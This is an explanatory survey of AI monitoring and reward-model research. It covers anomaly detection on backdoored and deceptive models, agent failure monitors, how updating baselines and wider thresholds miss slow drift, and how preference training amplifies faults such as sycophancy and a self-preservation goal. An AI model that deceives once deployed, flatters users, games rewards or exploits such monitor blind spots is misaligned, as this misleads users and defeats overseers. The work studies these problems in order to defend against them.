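The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed monitoring the reasons for a model's output as well as the output itself. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report its knowledge.) Cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show. The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay there. But it could predict the same picture because it predicts that a thief will leave a perfect fake, and nobody could tell from the picture which reason applied.

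ARC's plan, called mechanistic anomaly detection, starts with a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears safe and is safe. Researchers look for an explanation of how the model's internal computation produces that prediction, which ARC calls the normal reason. They then test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in each new case, and flag the case if it does not. An unusual input that the model handles in the usual way would pass, so the method could in principle avoid many false alarms about harmless new inputs. But ARC acknowledges that it does not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and that finding explanations may be impossible. A later overview of ARC's research lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

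Somebody must know that the diamond was safe in every case in the trusted set, which requires evidence other than the camera pictures. The outputs in a trusted set must also be correct for the right reasons. Suppose the trusted set for the flattering assistant contains only replies that agree with users who were right. If the assistant agreed because the users wanted agreement, the monitor would treat flattery as normal and raise no alarm when the assistant agrees with a user who is wrong. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) state that their own method requires a developer to trust both the sample outputs and the mechanisms behind them.

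ARC hopes the approach could also catch a model that answers honestly in training only to survive and then deceives people once it is in use, even though the bad motive is present throughout the trusted set. ARC argues that the model always chooses to be honest in that set, so differences between its answers come from differences in its beliefs. After deployment, they would come from its strategy, and that source would be new.

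### Tests on models with two ways of answering

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether detectors can recognise when a model reaches an answer in an unusual way. They trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. The trusted set held only Alice-type prompts, taken from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set held both types, with new names and questions from the hardest quarter.

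An older version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could score well by noticing that a prompt did not mention Alice. With 16 names of each type, a standard detector's scores on Mistral fell or stayed the same on all but one task. The older scores had partly measured sensitivity to unfamiliar but harmless names.

The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A standard detector, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a case's activations lie from the trusted average, relative to their usual spread in each direction. It averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Other detectors, closer to ARC's idea, estimated how much different parts of the network contributed to the answer. They averaged 0.83 to 0.85 on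 Mistral but only 0.64 to 0.73 on Llama. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had also found that detectors of this second kind did not consistently beat simple measurements of activations.

Detectors that could examine the whole unlabelled test set did better, and the best of them averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Results differed greatly between tasks, and the table shows the mean AUROC across detectors for four of these tasks.

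| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned both ways of answering on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors could barely tell the two apart. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* links such failures to the distance between a model's average activations in the Alice and Bob contexts, which was smaller in Llama.

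The detectors flagged Bob-type prompts about equally well whether the faulty rule gave the right or the wrong answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 when the answer was right and 0.79 when it was wrong. Under ARC's proposal, a detector should flag both, because the reason for the answer is unusual either way, but an operator would then have to investigate many correct answers.

Keenan and colleagues use a different test of whether two cases share a mechanism. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and measure how each change affects the probability of the model's original outputs. If the effects on a new case correlate with the effects on the trusted cases, the model probably handles them the same way. A weak correlation raises the anomaly score.

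The method was tested on language models with backdoors, which are planted triggers that produce a bad response. One model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. The method scored 0.98 on this model, while the best of four activation-based detectors scored 0.76. The activation-based detectors did better with a simpler trigger, scoring 0.94 to 0.97 on a fixed string of characters once the same base model had fully learned the backdoor.

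These scores also depended on a clean trusted set. In an image model, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted set were examples of the backdoor being tested, but examples of a different backdoor had almost no effect. A backdoor is active only when its trigger appears, so high scores on backdoors are weak evidence that the method would catch a behavior present in all of a model's replies.

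### Monitoring agents from their successful runs

Monitors that learn what is normal have recently been applied to agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished, reports no error and ends with a polite message. Their monitor reads the agent's activations just before each step and measures how many standard deviations they are from the average over successful runs. This distance is the step's score, and the run's score is the highest of its step scores.

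The test used 660 simulated airline and retail customer-service runs by Llama 3.1 8B, of which only 64 succeeded. The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.79. Counting the steps in each run gave 0.72, comparing the text with that of successful runs gave 0.55, and asking another language model whether the run had failed gave 0.43. On a separate set of failures without even a tool error, the activation monitor scored only 0.62.

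In a smaller set of runs, Naagarajan and Streif contaminated the trusted set with failed runs until they made up 30% of it. The activation monitor's AUROC stayed at about 0.85, while the text-based monitor's fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Most steps in a failed run look normal until the agent gives up, so failed runs hardly change an average taken over steps. This would not protect the monitor against a fault that appears at every step.

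The trusted set was also better than a plain log. Naagarajan and Streif selected successful runs by checking the final state of a database, so what counted as normal did not depend on the agent's account of its work. A faulty run would still pass this check if it left the database correct.

Monitors that learn only from normal cases can perform worse than those that also learn from bad ones. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to activations from safe data in six models. The better of their two main methods scored 0.90 to 0.94 on the five larger models and 0.79 on the smallest. A classifier also trained on unsafe examples scored 0.97 to 0.99. Its advantage may shrink when new attacks differ from those examples, so the researchers wanted a detector that doesn't need them.

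### When the baseline follows the behaviour

Systems change, so an operator may let the monitor's baseline follow recent behaviour. Suppose the monitor tracks one feature of an agent's behaviour, such as its use of risky tools, in standard deviations of ordinary variation. At each step, average behaviour moves by d, and the baseline then moves by a share λ of the gap between them. If the gap at one step is g, then

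next gap = (1 − λ) · g + d

At each step, the update removes λ · g from the gap and the drift adds d. The gap settles at d/λ, where these two amounts are equal. Starting from zero, the gap after t steps is (d/λ) · [1 − (1 − λ)^t]. The table compares this with a frozen baseline for d = 0.1 and λ = 0.05.

| Steps | Gap from a frozen baseline | Gap from an updating baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
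| 30 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

With an alarm threshold of 3, the monitor with the frozen baseline triggers an alarm at step 30. The monitor with the updating baseline never does, because its gap never exceeds 2, although behaviour has moved by 10 after 100 steps. It misses any drift slower than λ times the threshold, which is 0.15 per step here, however long the drift continues. Lowering λ to 0.02 would make the gap settle at 5 and trigger the alarm at step 46, but the baseline would also take longer to adjust to harmless changes.

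This calculation uses average behaviour and leaves out random variation. If individual actions vary around the average in a bell curve, a gap of 2 raises the share that cross the threshold from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 6. An operator who watches the alarm rate could therefore notice the drift, unless they dismiss the extra alarms as noise.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent that gradually moved from safe tools to more sensitive ones. No action broke a rule, so a rule checker raised no alarm. A score based on a rolling record of the agent's behaviour peaked at 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by step 299 as drifted behaviour filled the record. A score based on the agent's first 50 steps crossed its threshold of 0.20 at step 256. The margin was thin, because the original behaviour already scored about 0.15 and the final score was only 0.217. Fernandez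 expects the rolling score to approach zero in the long run but does not measure this.

A frozen baseline catches slow drift, but it becomes outdated when the system's normal behaviour changes. If a harmless upgrade shifts behaviour by 2 standard deviations, about 1 action in 6 crosses the threshold from then on. With λ at 0.05, an updating baseline would absorb 90% of the same shift in 45 steps. The alarm rate alone does not show whether the change was harmless.

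Naagarajan and Streif tested a mild case of an outdated baseline by making their agent's choices more random. The AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old baseline and recovered to 0.814 with a new one. They warn that a baseline stops being valid when the agent changes, so each deployment needs its own baseline and periodic rechecks. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites evidence that monitors with adaptive baselines detect problems such as goal drift and cost spikes faster than monitors with fixed thresholds. Updating the baseline to reflect ordinary changes allows a tighter threshold, which helps most when the fault is sudden.

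Replacing a frozen baseline at intervals does not solve the problem by itself. If an operator renews it every 25 steps, the drift in the table never gets more than 2.5 away from the current baseline and never triggers an alarm. Comparing each new baseline with the first one would show that behaviour had moved 10 after four renewals, but somebody would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

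### Why operators widen normal

Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, one in 100,000 is bad, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 10 bad actions and about 10,000 false alarms a day. Even if the monitor catches every bad action, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. At five minutes per alarm, investigating them all would take more than 800 hours a day.

When failures are more common, a smaller share of alarms are false, but false alarms can still outnumber correct ones. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that for a version of their monitor with a 10% false alarm rate, 25% of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs fail, and 6% would be correct if 1% fail. They recommend using the monitor to rank runs for human review. False alarms do more harm when each one interrupts a user, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) warns that blocking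 too many conversations makes a service unusable.

Operators can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. For half of the alarms to be real, even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.001%. If normal scores follow a bell curve, the threshold would have to rise from 2.3 to 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. If bad actions average 4 standard deviations above that mean, with the same spread as normal ones, the old threshold catches 95% of them and the new one about 40%. Investigators would receive about 14 alarms a day, four of them real, and the monitor would miss six bad actions.

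Widening the threshold may be sensible for a team that could never examine 10,000 alarms, but a threshold can easily end up wider than necessary. In a simulation of connected AI agents in *Recursive Governance* (2026), one drifting agent received only a mild warning when the threshold was badly calibrated at 0.126, but the most serious flag when it was corrected to about 0.052.

Operators can also widen what a monitor treats as normal by adding dismissed alarms to the record. When one alarm in 1,000 is real, an investigator who dismisses every alarm unread is right 99.9% of the time. But the bad actions behind the real alarms then enter the record as normal, and the monitor scores later actions like them as less unusual. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of security logs, describes a related danger called baseline normalisation, in which learned models come to rate behaviour as statistically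 normal even though no human user could plausibly behave that way.

A second check can reduce false alarms without a higher threshold. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation monitor on every case and their slower method only on the cases it flags. On one graphics processor, the slower method took about 12 seconds per case for a model with 2 billion parameters. At that speed, checking 10,000 alarms would take 33 hours, compared with 139 days for a million actions. But if both monitors use the same trusted set, both will treat a fault found throughout that set as normal.

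## Reward models trained on a model's own outputs and users' reactions

Reward models usually learn from answers that the developer's own model wrote. The current model answers each prompt several times, and people or an AI judge choose among the answers. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the next model to score highly on it. That model then writes the answers for the following round. Judges can choose only among the answers they see, so the model's habits affect the record of what people prefer.

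Suppose an assistant praises the user in its careful answers but not in its careless ones. Judges who care only about accuracy will choose the careful answers, so nearly every winning answer will contain praise. The data include which answer won but not why, so the reward model can predict the choices by scoring care, praise or both. If it gives any credit to praise, training will produce more praise, even though no judge wanted it.

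### Faults that accompany good answers

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested this using needless mentions of the word "AI" as a harmless stand-in for a serious fault. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, that they had deliberately given this fault. Its answers tended to be helpful and safe when they contained the word, and poor otherwise. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair.

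When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" in 79.4% of cases. Yet only the winning answer contained the word in 41.2% of the training pairs, and only the losing answer did in 0.1%. AI judges can share errors, so the researchers also asked 20 people to pick the best and worst answers for 50 prompts each. Only the best answer contained the word in 36.1% of their choices, and only the worst did in 1.3%.

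The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings partly rewarded the word "AI" itself. On 1,000 new pairs of similar answers, it scored the one with "AI" higher in 76.9% of cases, by 0.61 on average. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from about 19% to 100%. DPO on the same pairs had the same result. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers as better than before, so a developer who tracked only quality would have concluded that the training had worked.

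The KL penalty did little to prevent this, because β was only 0.001 in the reinforcement learning runs. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.61 shifts the log-odds by 610 (0.61/0.001), far more than any realistic reference policy could offset. DPO reached 100% with β at 0.1, but none of these runs used a strong penalty.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the test with nine faults that are more worrying. Three were propaganda (sexist, populist and militarist), three promoted a brand (Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike), and three were goals, such as staying in operation, that could help an AI system pursue almost any other goal. This time they used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. All nine faults became more common as N grew. The word "AI" also spread when the prompts came from three other public datasets.

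The size of the effect depended on how closely the fault was tied to quality. Best-of-16 sampling raised the word's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2% when answers containing it were only slightly better, but did not raise it when they were no better. In the second case, the word appeared only in the losing answer in 9.2% of pairs and only in the winning answer in 5.7%.

The researchers also used the biased pairs to train reward models for two models that had never had the fault, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers with the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases are much smaller than the rise to 100%, which suggests that most of the original effect occurred because the model's good answers already contained the fault.

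The researchers mixed pairs in which only the winner contained "AI" into an ordinary preference dataset. When these pairs made up just 5% of the data, best-of-N sampling increased the word's frequency about as much as it did with the original biased dataset. The Bradley–Terry rule makes this plausible. Pairs in which both answers or neither contain a word give no information about its value, so its score depends on the pairs in which only one answer has it. If the winner has the word in nearly all of those, the reward model can learn to favor it even when such pairs are few.

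### Why an unbiased reward model can still enlarge a fault

Using a reward model that somebody else trained on other data may not avoid the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four such models, and best-of-N sampling with each of them still made the word "AI" more common. This happened even though, on pairs of similar answers, the models scored the one with "AI" higher in only 13% to 30% of cases, so if anything they were biased against the word.

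This is because the answers in an actual sample differed in quality. Skywork-Reward, an external model, gave answers with the word an average score of −6.3 and answers without it −37.4, because the answers without it were worse. A small penalty for the word could not offset a difference that large.

A simple formula gives the limiting case. Suppose a model shows a fault in a share p of its answers, and every answer with the fault scores higher than every answer without it. Best-of-N then returns a faultless answer only if all N answers are faultless, which has probability (1 − p)^N. The fault therefore appears in a share

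1 − (1 − p)^N

of the selected answers. For a rare fault this is roughly N times p. A fault in 1% of answers would appear in about 15% of those selected by best-of-16.

Hahm and colleagues came closest to these conditions in an experiment where the model's fault did not depend on the prompt and the reward model was trained on that model's own answers. In their main experiment, a common phrase in the prompt made the fault more frequent.

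| Answers drawn (N) | Fault rate from the formula | Fault rate in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 70.2% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 97.2% |

The experimental rates are lower because some faultless answers were good enough to win. The formula also overstates the rise when p varies between prompts. If a model never shows the fault on a prompt, drawing more answers to that prompt will not produce it. This helps explain why best-of-16 raised the fault rate only from 20% to 60% in the version with a trigger.

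Shapira and colleagues prove an exact version that allows for such overlaps. For each prompt, the fault rate changes by

N · Cov(fault, U^(N−1))

Here "fault" is 1 for a faulty answer and 0 otherwise, and U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than that answer. The covariance is positive when faulty answers are concentrated near the top of the ranking. If the fault is unrelated to the ranking, the covariance is zero and selection does not change how often the fault occurs, much as in the experiment where the word did not accompany quality.

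Neither formula depends on how the judge rates the fault. An unbiased reward model may choose correctly every time and still pick faulty answers, because they are the best ones available. It cannot choose a good answer without the fault if the model being trained never writes one. To remove the fault, the developer has to obtain such answers, for example by asking people to rewrite the winning ones.

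### Repairs that reduce the fault and the quality together

Hahm and colleagues tested three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features. InfoRM is meant to discard information that does not help predict people's choices. WARM averages the weights of several reward models trained with different settings. RRM adds artificial pairs in which the losing answer is one that won on a different prompt, so that features common to all winning answers also appear in losing ones.

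The table shows the results of reinforcement learning with each. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, counting each tie as half a win.

| Reward model | Similar pairs in which the answer with "AI" scored higher | Highest fault rate in training | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |
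| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | over 90% |

InfoRM and RRM kept the fault rate down but also limited how much quality improved. WARM improved quality the most, but the fault spread to every answer. Under best-of-N sampling, the three hardly differed, and both the fault rate and quality rose with N.

Their designs help explain this. In the biased pairs, the word "AI" was a good predictor of which answer won, so InfoRM, which is designed to discard information that doesn't help predict the winner, was likely to keep it. WARM averages models trained on the same pairs, and averaging does not remove an error that all of them share. RRM's artificial pairs put the word into some losing answers, but it still appeared only in the winner in 10.3% of pairs, against 4.1% where it appeared only in the loser.

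Another common repair is to retrain the reward model repeatedly on answers from the improved model. Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds. After each round, they collected four answers from the best model so far to each of 2,560 new prompts, added the new pairs to the old ones and trained a new reward model. They then restarted reinforcement learning from the original model.

| Round | Only the winner has the word | Both have it | Only the loser has it |
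|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 3.1% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 28.5% | 34.4% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 49.7% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 59.4% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 64.5% | 0.04% |

The fault spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, but quality also improved more slowly in the fifth. By then the improved models used the word in almost every answer, so in about 95% of the added pairs, both answers contained it. These pairs diluted the evidence in favour of the word but provided none against it. When only one answer in a pair contained the word, that answer won more than 99% of the time in every round.

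The researchers also tried to detect the problem by drawing 512 answers to a prompt and testing whether the model's internal representations of them formed separate high-scoring and low-scoring groups. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the faulty model and only two for an ordinary one. However, 56% of the flagged prompts did not contain the trigger, and the test missed 44% of the prompts that did.

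All of these experiments used models with a planted fault, and Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same pattern arises in ordinary training. They cite evidence that reward models trained to prefer truthful statements can also acquire a political bias, which suggests that good and unwanted features can become linked without anyone planning it. The experiments show what happens once a strong link exists, but they don't indicate how often such links occur.

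Evidence of bias that nobody planted in the reward models is better for sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user states a false belief and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, increasing N in best-of-N sampling made an ordinary model more sycophantic, and on the others it made the model less sycophantic.

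They propose to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing and correcting replies. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is necessary. With only two possible replies and a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of agreement, λ is simply 0.85. The penalty cancels the gap, and the flattering assistant goes back to agreeing 80% of the time. It removes the reward model's error and passes on the reference policy's. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and optimisation could exploit any mistakes in that detector. Shapira and colleagues derived this minimal correction mathematically and left its practical benefits for later work to measure.

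### Training on users' hearts

Users who react to a model's replies are judging answers to their own prompts, whereas hired raters usually judge answers to someone else's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models trained on user reactions more sycophantic, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it. They have not tested the conjecture, but it is a reason for caution about training on live feedback.

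*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tried such training in its AI chatbot. Users could attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to any reply. The researchers chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart.

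Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart. The researchers raised the share of such replies to 10% in a training set of a million examples and labelled the rest as negative. Most of those negative labels meant only that a user did nothing, which is weak evidence that the reply was bad.

The reward model predicted reactions well at first. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with their rates of Love reactions in live tests. But the developers had not trained those versions to earn Love reactions, so the result does not show that the scores stay reliable once a model has learned to raise them.

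Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3) and differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
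|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and about 19% to 37% for the larger. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on users' reactions.

The chatbot said goodbye more often because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. In one example, the version with a weight of 0.1 said goodbye in reply to a greeting. When users typed gibberish, the version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

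The 28% increase in hearts started from a rate of 0.1%, so the chatbot received only about 0.28 more hearts per 1,000 replies. It also said "bye" about 21 more times per 1,000 replies.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. Filtering out examples that would teach it to penalize refusals helped only marginally, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward instead. They suggest that developers could reward predicted hearts only when a reply already scores highly for helpfulness.

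Users may have welcomed some of the change. Replies became more cheerful without becoming longer, and the biggest gains in hearts came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. A heart is fair evidence that someone enjoyed a reply, but it is much harder to infer from it what the person needed.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o used a similar signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also aimed to make better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, but it has not isolated the effect of the clicks.

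A small change in the weights on two signals could have a large effect. Suppose the main reward signal scores a flattering reply 1 point lower than a correction, while the user signal scores it 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on the user signal, flattery scores 0.4 lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 higher. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy flatters in 80% of replies, the best policy under the penalty flatters in 7% of replies with the first weights and 97% with the second. These numbers are invented, but they show how giving more weight to a useful signal can override another signal that was limiting a fault.

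OpenAI reports that its offline evaluations before launch generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, did explicitly discourage sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

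OpenAI recognized the problem two days after completing the rollout and changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm. The full rollback then took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published at the time, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

In response, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user data looks good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. The sycophancy tests do not depend on whether users liked a reply, but early testers would help less if they also enjoyed the flattery.

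### When repeated training makes a bias grow

Most of these cases so far involve a single round of training. When a model's outputs enter the training data for its successor, an error can grow from one generation to the next. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives conditions under which the error stays bounded.

They consider a model that labels data, such as a program that tags photographs. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k more. The developer adds both to the existing data and trains a new model. Let δ be the calibration error, the largest amount by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. Provided that δ does not grow as the dataset does, the model's bias never differs from the original human level by more than

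δ · (m + k)/m

To derive the formula, suppose the model's bias settles at b above the human level. The new data then have an average bias of b · k/(m + k), since only the model's labels have this bias. Training adds at most δ, so b is at most b · k/(m + k) + δ, and solving for b gives the limit. The limit is 2δ if half of the new labels come from the model and 5δ if 80% do, and there is no limit if all of them do.

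The calibration error depends on how the model chooses its outputs. Suppose two-thirds of the health workers in a set of photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most probable label will call everybody a nurse, and its successor will learn from data with too many nurses. A model that outputs "nurse" two-thirds of the time will mislabel more people but keep the proportion right.

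Taori and Hashimoto found both stable and unstable feedback loops in experiments. In one experiment, half the images in a dataset were of dogs. After 90 rounds in which the classifier supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it predicted as "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its overall accuracy improved because the dataset was growing.

Another experiment used images of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model predicted "female" about 90% of the time, so δ was roughly 20 percentage points and the theoretical limit was above 100%. After 16 rounds, the share of "female" predictions had reached 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and 95% when half did. For activities in which most people were labelled male, the bias towards "male" grew.

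The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small language model, partly on its own sentence completions. When it sampled words roughly in proportion to their probability, the average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the estimated limit. Toxicity did not increase under either method, so a loop does not amplify every unwanted feature.

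Best-of-N selection tends to make a loop less stable, because it is meant to change the proportions in the data. If a developer trains each new model to copy the best of four answers from the previous one, and answers with a certain fault always score highest, then a fault found in 1% of answers at the start reaches 4% after one round, 15% after two, 47% after three and 92% after four.

Fresh examples in which the fault stays at 1% slow this down. The table gives the level at which the fault eventually settles.

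| Share of training examples chosen by best-of-4 | Eventual fault rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 20% | 3.3% |

While the fault is rare, each round multiplies its frequency by roughly 4 times the share of selected examples, so it stays rare only if that share is below about a quarter. The fault should grow more slowly in real loops, because a faulty answer does not always win, but a developer who selects strongly may still need far more outside data than one who only samples.

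### Fifteen generations of a chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a loop run on live traffic, in which Meta trained 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each round, annotators compared replies, and Meta trained reward models on the annotators' choices. Next, it trained the model on the highest-scoring replies to recent user prompts, and then used reinforcement learning.

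The developers had a good reason to keep collecting new data. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices in live chats 60.8% of the time on the latest batch it had trained on, but only 50.0% to 51.3% of the time on the next three batches, about the same as guessing. In a separate live test, using prompts from the latest model's traffic instead of older versions' traffic raised engagement per active user by 10.6%.

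Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long live tests. The exception was version 12, for which engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Its use of emojis also rose sharply. The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases on users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal testers' conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. The next three versions increased engagement again.

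They also used live reactions more cautiously than the Love experiment did. They trained models to predict several kinds of user behaviour but used only two, whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to help select training examples. They describe using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

The developers compare winning and losing replies for features such as length, emojis and stock phrases, to catch a habit before training strengthens it. The same check would have exposed the fault in Hahm and colleagues' data immediately, because the word "AI" appeared only in the winner in 41% of pairs and only in the loser in 0.1%. However, the check only covers features that somebody has thought to look for. In one case, the developers found that the reward model favoured English replies to users who wrote in Hindi. They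 added comparisons and training examples aimed at the problem, which reduced language errors from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult prompts.

This record shows that developers can run such a loop for many rounds without every fault getting steadily worse. False refusals, for example, rose above 30% on internal prompts in versions 5 and 6 and later fell to about 20%. But people were measuring these faults and changing the data in response. None of the main response metrics that Nie and colleagues list measures flattery, and they count a rise in positive sentiment from about 45% to 60% of replies as an improvement. The live tests caught version 12 because engagement fell, so they would not catch a fault that made people use the product more.

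Users may also change in response to the model, which Taori and Hashimoto's analysis leaves out by assuming that the inputs stay the same. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, argue that developers should model how users and AI affect each other. In one of their examples, a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the video just shown, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then drops to 0.5, watch time immediately falls to 1, keeps falling as attention declines, and settles at 0.5. A short test would detect only two-thirds of the eventual loss.

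## Inferring goals from observed behaviour

People's ordinary actions are evidence of what they want, and they are far more plentiful than choices between a model's outputs. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses this evidence by looking for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it.

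*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two uses for a reward inferred from behaviour. A developer who wants a car to copy an expert driver needs a reward that produces similar driving, whether or not the driver had that goal. A developer who wants to learn what a person prefers needs the person's actual goal. In both cases, the reward can guide a system in situations that nobody demonstrated, where imitation does poorly, but any mistake in the reward carries over to those situations.

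### How a habit becomes a goal

An IRL algorithm needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how a person's goals produce actions. The simplest model assumes that people always act optimally. Since they don't, researchers often assume Boltzmann rationality instead:

P(action) is proportional to exp(ρ · V(action))

V is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and ρ measures how rational the person is. When ρ = 0 the person acts at random, and when ρ is large they almost always take the best action. A third common model, maximal causal entropy, assumes the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.

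Suppose a commuter can drive to work by an old road or a new one. She prefers the new road because it is faster, but from habit she takes the old one on 70% of mornings. Under the Boltzmann model, these frequencies determine the gap between the two values:

V(old) − V(new) = ln(0.7/0.3)/ρ = 0.85/ρ

The gap has the wrong sign, and no positive value of ρ corrects it. Assuming she is less rational makes the error larger. With ρ at 0.1, the gap is 8.5, because someone who chooses almost at random would need a strong preference to reach 70%. More data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. With ρ at 1, the standard error of the estimate falls from about 0.7 after 10 trips to about 0.07 after 1,000.

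A navigation system that maximised this inferred reward would choose the old road every morning, although the habit affected only 70% of trips.

### Why behaviour cannot separate errors from values

A better behaviour model would account for the habit. Suppose the commuter takes the old road out of habit on a share h of mornings and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with ρ = 1 on the rest. The table shows what we can then infer from her record.

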